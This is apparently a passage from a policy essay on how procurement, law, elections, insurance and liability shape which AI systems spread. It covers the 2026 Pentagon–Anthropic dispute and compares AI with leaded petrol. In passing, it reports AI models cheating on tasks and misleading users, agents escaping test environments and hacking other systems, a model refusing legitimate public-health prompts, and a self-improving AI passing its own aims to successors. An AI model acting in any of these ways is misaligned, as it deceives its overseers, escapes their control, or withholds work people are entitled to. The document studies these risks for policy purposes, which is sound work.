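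Harris suggests allocating resources by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of by human judgement. This should help with tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs. It helps less if a system can cheat on the task, as models already do, or if the quality people care about has no objective test. A score for speed or accuracy also doesn't measure how a system treats people. Good average behaviour may not be enough either. Harris shows that if a single badly misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, the harm from such systems can outweigh the benefits of all the others, even if they are rare.

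Boudry and Friederich also argue that there is no special reason to expect selfishness from self-improving AI. A system that plans its own successors uses foresight, so the process is no more blind than breeding by humans. That may be true, but the foresight would be the AI's, and the successors would suit the AI's aims. If those aims differ from its developers', the system could deliberately pass them on, much faster than selection would. Boudry and Friederich take such scenarios seriously but don't count them as natural selection. Their argument is therefore strongest while people choose the next generation and can check what they are choosing, and it weakens as people hand that work to AI.

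## How armed forces and agencies choose AI systems

Governments also help decide which AI systems spread. They buy for large numbers of people at once, write their own contract terms, and can test a model before anyone relies on it. They should therefore be better than most private customers at spotting a dangerous system, if their officials have an incentive to check.

### What officials gain from a purchase

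An official choosing an AI system spends public money on something that mostly other people will use and has to justify the choice to superiors and lawmakers, whereas someone who pays for a chatbot spends their own money and keeps the subscription if they like the answers. The official's superiors may care about capability, speed of delivery and price, as a private customer does. They may also care whether the supplier goes along with government policy, which matters to very few private customers.

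A buyer's criteria determine how much safety affects its choice. Suppose an agency awards bidders up to 70 points for capability and 30 for quick delivery. A developer that spends an extra month on testing might lose 10 points for slower delivery and gain none. If the agency moved 20 of the capability points to an independent test of reliability, the extra month would raise the developer's total whenever it added more than 10 points to the test score.

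Armed forces have a strong reason to want reliable systems, because a faulty one can kill their own soldiers. They have less reason to worry about harm to civilians near a target or to people under surveillance, since neither group has a say in the purchase. The law may not make up for this. The European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), so a European army's own buying rules matter more.

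### The US military strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told American commanders that the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is to become an "AI-first" fighting force. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Department of War, 2026) includes seven leading projects. One of them, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. Another develops AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

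The strategy is full of deadlines:

| Measure | Deadline or frequency |
|---|---|
| Military users get the latest AI models | Within 30 days of public release |
| Each service, command and agency picks at least three more AI projects to speed up | Within 30 days |
| The department sets benchmarks for "model objectivity" | Within 90 days |
| The seven leading projects give their first demonstrations | Within six months |
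| AI contracts include a clause allowing "any lawful use" | Within 180 days |
| Projects report on their progress and speed of deployment | Monthly |

The strategy makes the 30-day rule a "primary procurement criterion". It gives the same status to objectivity, which it contrasts with "ideological 'tuning'", but not to price, reliability or anything else.

Funding and careers also depend on speed. The department's AI office ranks projects by speed and impact, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose resources. An officer who delays a system for another round of tests will look slow in the next monthly report, and will find it hard to show a superior that the tests prevented an accident.

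Hegseth treats testing and approval partly as obstacles. In a passage on eliminating "blockers", he lists "test and evaluation and certification" along with security approvals, contracting and hiring. The wording is unclear, and may mean only that tests should go faster. But a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, which could include testing requirements.

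Hegseth also weighs speed against alignment. He writes that the department must accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

### Reasons for the strategy, and objections

The department's main reason is that it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is in a race with its adversaries. If those adversaries adopt better AI first, American soldiers will suffer because of the delay. Commercial models also improve so quickly that an army with the usual approval times would always be using old ones. Hegseth adds that people learn fastest by trying systems in the field and getting feedback within days.

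Safety can also be an argument for speed. The strategy describes new models as "smarter and more robust every day". If that is right, a slow approval process leaves soldiers with a less reliable model for longer.

But newer models aren't always safer. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was worse than the version it replaced, and OpenAI noticed the fault within a weekend of its public release. The 30-day rule would leave time to catch a fault like that. It gives much less protection against faults that appear only in military work, because the public doesn't use the model for that work.

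Rare faults take a lot of testing to rule out. To be 95% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, testers need about 300,000 runs without a failure, or 10,000 a day for 30 days. Simulations could run that many tests, but field exercises couldn't. One of the seven projects is meant to improve the department's simulations. Testers could also start earlier if developers gave them a model before its release.

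The line about imperfect alignment also applies one judgement to very different uses. It seems reasonable for an assistant that drafts supply reports, since a clerk can correct a bad draft, but it is much harder to defend for an agent that helps choose targets, where nobody can undo a mistake. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, rejects the idea that the only options are fast deployment with few safeguards or no deployment at all. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Horowitz, argues for adopting AI while building the means to check it.

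### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The "any lawful use" clause led to a conflict between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The contract terms allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with these limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

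That autumn, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei wrote that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

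Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

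Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The district court explains that one of them concerns the danger that an adversary might sabotage a national security system.

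The Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had just written a four-page memo to justify the designation. It describes Anthropic as a "hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Two days later, he emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the deal's protections were "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court as individuals, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the Pentagon had little trouble replacing Anthropic. Constantin reported that it had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic by 10 September. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified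 AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was already introducing frontier models tuned for military use.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it.

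Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic could sabotage Claude. Once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version themselves before using it. By the end, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and was relying mainly on its distrust of the company.

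The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to designate a company that had refused these uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

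That worry has some basis. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Michael also said that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) supports the Pentagon on the general principle that a supplier of vital AI shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses.

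But some of the reasoning for labeling Anthropic a supply risk would apply to every developer. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). That description also fits the models that replaced Claude. If unpredictability is the danger, a contract that forbids autonomous killing makes the system less dangerous.

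Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case. The designation upheld in that ruling remains in force in the meantime. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

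Congress may ban designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. A defence bill included such a ban in July, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

### Whether a developer can keep its limits

Anthropic kept its two limits and survived. Other parts of the government stayed interested in its technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. A developer with a model that the government badly wants can probably resist pressure longer than one with an ordinary product.

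Anthropic still took a financial risk by refusing the clause. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic told the district court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the possible loss was at least 20 times the agreement's annual value. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. A smaller developer that saw this might well accept the clause.

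The limits also applied only to Anthropic. They could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could go to a supplier with fewer objections, and Hegseth had said so in February. Even for Claude, the limits depended on the Pentagon's good faith, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

The courts disagree about what provoked the punishment. If Judge Lin is right, it was mainly Anthropic's public criticism, and a developer that refused quietly might only lose the contract. If the appeals ruling stands, the refusal itself can justify a designation. Under both rulings, the Pentagon can still buy from someone else, so a developer could not impose its limits on an unwilling buyer.

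This case fits poorly with the expectation that people will reject dangerous AI. The Pentagon rejected the developer after it said its product was unsafe for two uses. To the Pentagon, the danger was a system that might not follow orders.

### The national security memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells American security agencies to adopt AI faster and also sets standards for it. Nguyen and Horowitz describe four main requirements. A system must be:

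- reliable enough to do its job as required
- robust enough to keep working in conditions nobody expected
- steerable, so that it follows the commander's intent
- controllable if it starts to drift from that intent.

Under President Biden, a civilian standards body tested frontier models, but developers could choose whether to take part. The new memorandum makes assurance a term of the contract and has the security agencies build their own evaluations, including a dedicated test range. Nguyen reads it as requiring agencies to test a system before deployment, monitor it in use and be able to cut it off as soon as it goes wrong. This could give developers a strong incentive to build models that pass the tests, because they would lose sales if their models failed.

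The memorandum also fits badly with the January strategy. Nguyen says that it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements, whereas Hegseth ranked one above the other. An officer who has to choose between speed and safeguards can look up the 30-day deadline, but can't easily look up how reliable a system must be. Until the agencies have good tests, the speed targets will probably be easier to enforce.

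The memorandum mostly uses "control" to mean control by the government. No company may disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, and must bring in several competing suppliers so that none becomes indispensable. A ban on hidden "kill switches" is reasonable because an army can't depend on a weapon that its maker can turn off. But the ban also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault has to persuade the government to act.

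The memorandum forbids unlawful domestic surveillance and gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its rules on autonomous weapons. Nguyen points out that it doesn't settle whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what is lawful. In practice the executive branch usually decides first, because it uses the system. A court can correct its decision only if somebody finds out and sues, which is difficult when the use is secret. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits.

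A ban on *unlawful* surveillance also doesn't address Anthropic's fear that AI would allow new kinds of mass surveillance that are still legal because lawmakers never imagined them.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thinks the White House has kept more of Biden's policy than it admits. He approves of making human commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. But he questions whether this arrangement can be trusted, because a chain of command protects people only if those at the top respect the limits that courts and Congress set.

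### Security checks on civilian purchases

Civilian agencies have a longer record of requiring suppliers to pass safety checks, at least for computer security. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for government use. According to the district court, Claude received FedRAMP authorisation in June 2025 at the highest levels for unclassified work. Two months later, Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

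A rule like this rewards developers for protecting government data. The order of events suggests that the certificate helped Anthropic reach civilian buyers, but that sequence is weak evidence that the rule changed what they bought, since they might have chosen Claude anyway. The certificate also covers only part of what makes an AI system dangerous, because a model can cheat on its tasks or mislead its users even if the cloud service it runs on is very hard to break into.

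It also did not protect Anthropic when policy changed. On 27 February 2026, the GSA suspended all of Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. Neither had found a new security flaw. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin later barred agencies from carrying out Trump's order, but each agency may still drop Claude for its own lawful reasons.

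## What moves lawmakers to restrict or permit deployment

A government's laws about AI apply to the whole country, while its purchases mainly determine which systems its own staff use. Lawmakers can therefore protect people who could be harmed by a system they never bought, which buyers and developers often have little reason to do. Whether lawmakers do this depends a good deal on who rewards or punishes them for it.

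### Why a small industry can outweigh a large public

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $1 billion each per year and prevent $10 billion of expected harm per year, spread evenly over 340 million Americans. The country would gain $5 billion a year. Each developer could sensibly spend hundreds of millions of dollars to stop the rule, but it is worth only about $29 a year to each citizen. That is hardly enough to justify spending an evening reading the bill, and a citizen who does nothing gets the same protection if other people campaign for it.

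An accident can reverse this. It creates victims who have as much at stake as a company does, and everyone else learns about the danger from the news without any effort. Lawmakers who opposed a rule before the accident may also fear being blamed for the next one. Sudden harms with an obvious cause should have the strongest effect. A gradual loss of jobs, or a fault an evaluator finds in a test, gives voters much less to react to.

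Data centres fit this pattern well, because much of their burden falls on particular places, where residents can see it. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November 2026. This is good evidence that the industry can lose to voters, but weaker evidence about dangerous models, since common objections to data centres are electricity bills and the effect on nearby communities.

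### What voters want and how much they care

Most Americans want stricter rules for AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an October poll in which 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and frequent AI users wanted more. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that in late September, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards. Figures like these can overstate support for any particular law, because respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster.

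Voters also care more about other issues than about AI. When Navigator Research asked people to pick the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus, only 21% included AI, compared with 61% for inflation and 41% for healthcare. So at most about a third of the people who wanted more regulation could have put AI in their top five. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters on election day named the economy as the most important issue, and three in ten named the state of democracy. An August survey by Ipsos (2026) reported 14 named problems facing the country, and AI was not one of them.

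But the share who put AI in their top five has risen quickly, from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The rise is consistent with alarm over the break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents after it, but it could also be an effect of the election campaign, or of AI executives' own warnings, which came in the same months.

Even a voter whose top issue is AI may not know which party to reward. In Labow's figures, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October found that 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (Sun Media, 2026), which reported the poll, said Congress had still not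 passed a bill to regulate AI.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to influence the November 2026 elections through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates. The industry had played almost no part in earlier elections. This time, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

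The money came from both sides of the argument about regulation. The network Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave another $25 million. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that none of the company's money went to elections. Olson describes an industry that lobbies as one group against a scattered public, but here part of the industry funded the public's side.

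These are some of the contests they targeted, with results from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Contest | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a group that supports data centres: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
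| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
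| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

(White puts the AI money in South Carolina lower, at nearly $4.1 million.)

These results don't show what voters think of AI policy, because Democrats won control of Congress and took five of the six general election contests in the table, regardless of which network had backed or opposed them. Republicans funded by the pro-safety network also lost. AI did come up in some campaigns. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks that anger over data centres helped shape key races.

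The New York primary is the most interesting case because Bores had co-written the state's RAISE Act, one of the first American laws on frontier models. Leading the Future's side opposed him, and he lost. But money alone doesn't explain the defeat, since Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. A state legislator considering a similar law might still notice that Bores's opponents spent $8.1 million against him because of his.

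That deterrent may be worth more to the donors than any single seat. According to Sledge, AI donors copied their method from the cryptocurrency industry. They build up an enormous fund, use it to punish some opponents, and give money to allies in both parties. The method works only while politicians believe in it. The main cryptocurrency network advertised a success rate of about 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 contests where its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Stan reports that Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

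### Investment and share prices

AI companies also have influence because the economy now depends partly on them. The economist Jason Furman estimated in November that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend. These gains are modest relative to the whole economy, but politicians can point to new jobs more easily than to a disaster that a law prevented.

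Millions of people have savings in shares, which gives them a financial interest in the AI industry's success. On 5 November, two days after the election, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5%. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres. Nobody can say how much of the fall the election caused, but lawmakers who vote for strict rules must now expect some voters to blame them the next time share prices fall.

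Investors don't seem to need much reassurance about safety. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, as Basu describes it, included both a path to a value above $2 trillion and a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was the Trump administration's main response to that summer's AI incidents. The leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that a company with frontier models should have:

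- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

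No layer gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a release. An auditor who thinks a model is dangerous can do no more than tell the board committee. The committee might be able to insist on a delay, but only if the company's own rules allow it, as OpenAI's do. The accord is voluntary and names no penalty for ignoring it. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that such controls don't always work, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

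The accord may still do some good. A company that has publicly promised an outside audit would be embarrassed to skip one. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which a later law could make compulsory. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed to think the accord was sufficient, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

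Most voters want the government to regulate AI rather than let companies police themselves. In a Harvard/Harris survey reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% wanted a bipartisan government agency to do this. When Navigator Research asked people to name the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, only 21% included AI companies.

Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown is competition with China. He answered calls for a slower pace with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War*. He has also promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution. The accord fits these aims because it doesn't limit speed.

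### What existing law lets a government do

Very little federal law on frontier models is compulsory. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an order of 2 June 2026 that created a new government review of frontier models before release, which developers can decline. The harshest federal action against a developer that year was against Anthropic, after the company refused to allow two military uses of its model.

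The binding rules come from a few states and the European Union:

| Law | In force | What developers must do | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
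| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties | Independent audits every year from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models, report serious incidents | The European Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

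The state laws mainly force developers to reveal information. A developer must publish safety rules, but it largely decides what they contain. Kwon and Casper complain that officials can't verify what developers file, but this applies less to Illinois, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state to require independent audits. The fines are small for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, which takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Its maximum European fine would be $600 million.

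Of these four laws, the EU's gives a government the clearest power to keep a dangerous model off the market. It may soon face its first big test. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, because their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Act would not apply even if a developer caused serious damage with a model it had not yet released.

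Federal politicians have tried several times to override the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The White House (2026) then proposed a national policy framework, which Congress has not enacted.

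Whether a national law would make people less safe depends on what it contained. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Developers would then have a single set of rules, and people in states without such laws would gain protection. A law that replaced the state rules with something like the accord would leave the public with only promises for protection.

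The new Congress could pass stricter rules, but Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A strict law therefore probably needs either his agreement or many Republican votes. Republican lawmakers might provide those votes, since 61% of Republican voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted stricter regulation.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Lawmakers can also make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, without prescribing precautions in advance. This suits AI, where the developer usually knows more than the regulator.

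Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million by releasing a system with a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion cyber disaster, an expected harm of $200 million. The developer profits from the release if victims can't sue, but if courts would make it pay for all the harm, it does better to wait until it has cut the risk below 0.25%.

Courts usually apply *negligence*, which requires victims to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is hard when the whole industry takes the same poor precautions. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has a reason to look for precautions nobody else has thought of.

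Neither rule works well if the developer can't pay for the harm it causes. If the company in the example has only $2 billion in assets, a disaster would bankrupt it, but it would lose no more than the $2 billion. Its expected cost is then $20 million, so it releases the system.

Compulsory insurance is meant to solve this problem. If the developer had to insure itself for the full $20 billion, an insurer that agreed about the risk would charge at least $200 million. The developer could lower the premium only by convincing the insurer that the system was safer, and the insurer, with its own money at risk, would have good reason to inspect the system first. The insurance market would in effect fund the kind of outside evaluation that METR now does on the companies' terms.

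Insurers may not want to cover AI accidents. They set prices from past losses, and there have been few serious AI accidents so far. A single flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. A government could limit how much insurance it requires or promise to pay losses above some amount, but taxpayers would then carry part of the risk again.

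Some disasters are too large for any insurer to cover. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked causing one. If an incident that did $1 million of damage could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for some of that risk as well as the damage. This would matter in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which did little economic harm. But a judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen.

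### Objections to stricter rules

Rules can delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. A test that delays a model for three months also delays whatever medical or scientific work people would have done with it. Large developers can also afford compliance much more easily than small ones. New York's law addresses this by covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a smaller company could then build a dangerous model without being subject to the law.

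Another worry is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. AI regulators are especially vulnerable because they depend on developers for information and expertise. OpenAI published its plan for a federal framework in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, while, as Khan notes, policymakers in Washington were still looking for their own approach. Captured rules may be too weak, or strict in ways that mostly hurt smaller competitors. The risk of capture is a reason for having auditors whom developers neither choose nor pay, but it is a poor argument for self-regulation, which gives companies control of the rules from the start.

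The strength of the objection about foreign rivals depends on what a rule restricts. A rule about which models companies may sell in Europe applies equally to Chinese and American developers with European customers, so neither gains an advantage in that market. A limit on training in the United States applies only to developers who train there, so Trump's argument is much stronger in that case.

The length of the delay matters. If the American lead over Chinese models is six to twelve months, as Amodei estimates, holding back each release by two months for testing would use up between a sixth and a third of it, provided research continued in the meantime. Stopping research for a year would use up all of it, unless China stopped too. Former US vice president Kamala Harris has called for international agreements on AI, and China says it favours cooperation.

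## What the adoption of earlier technologies shows

Most laws on frontier AI are too new to evaluate, but other dangerous products have a longer history. In some industries, safer products replaced dangerous ones, while in others people kept buying a dangerous product for decades after experts warned about it.

### Leaded petrol

Early car engines often "knocked": some of the fuel ignited at the wrong moment and wasted power. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon of petrol prevented this, at a cost of about a penny. Kovarik writes in *ETHYL* (2005) that it wasn't technically the best additive they had found, but it was cheap and they thought it would make more money. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated that it could bring in about $36 million a year.

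Experts recognised the danger before leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Scientists at Harvard, Yale and MIT warned GM privately, and a chemist who had worked for years with tetraethyl lead, the additive, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether the additive might seriously threaten public health. GM's Thomas Midgley replied that the company had given the problem serious thought, though it had no experimental data.

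In October 1924, workers making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and became violent, and five died within a week. Kovarik counts at least 19 deaths at that refinery and two other companies' plants, while The Conversation's *A century of tragedy* puts the total at 17. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

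The workers' deaths were easy to see, but they came from handling concentrated lead. Drivers bought a very dilute version that made their cars run better. The companies said this version was harmless, and in May 1925 GM and Standard Oil told a government conference that it had no substitute. Kovarik found that the companies knew this was false. Petrol with 10–20% ethyl alcohol prevented knocking just as well, and about two dozen other countries already used it. A few months after the conference, a Standard Oil executive wrote to GM that blends with benzene were as good as leaded petrol or better.

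The Surgeon General then gave a committee of experts about seven months to assess the danger to the public. The committee relied partly on a test by the industry's laboratory that suggested 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*, found "no good grounds" for a ban. They warned that longer and wider exposure might cause chronic disease, and wanted the research to continue.

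Independent research instead stalled for about 40 years, while the lead industry funded its own studies. The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, was also medical director of the company that sold the lead additive. He argued that lead was natural in the body and harmless below a certain level, and doctors used his threshold for lead poisoning until 1980. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz) describes pressure on scientists and health officials in the 1920s to play down the danger.

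The correction began with the geochemist Clair Patterson, who was trying to work out the age of the earth but found that lead from everyday sources kept contaminating his samples. In 1965, he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. He lost his research funding and nearly lost his job. In the 1970s, car makers switched to engines that ran on unleaded petrol, partly because lead ruins the catalytic converters they needed to meet new pollution limits. By Kovarik's account, leaded petrol was off the American market by 1986, 63 years after it went on sale, and Europe had banned it by 2000.

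In 2022, Michael McFarland, Mathew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood exposure to leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each. A parent could not have noticed a loss that small in their own child, let alone traced it to petrol. Drivers who suspected the danger had little to gain by refusing leaded petrol, because they would still have breathed everyone else's exhaust.

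### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 airliner that burned less fuel, and airlines ordered it in large numbers. Boeing responded the next year by putting bigger engines on its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on the reading of a single sensor, and most pilots didn't know the software existed. When the sensor failed on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, the planes crashed and 346 people died.

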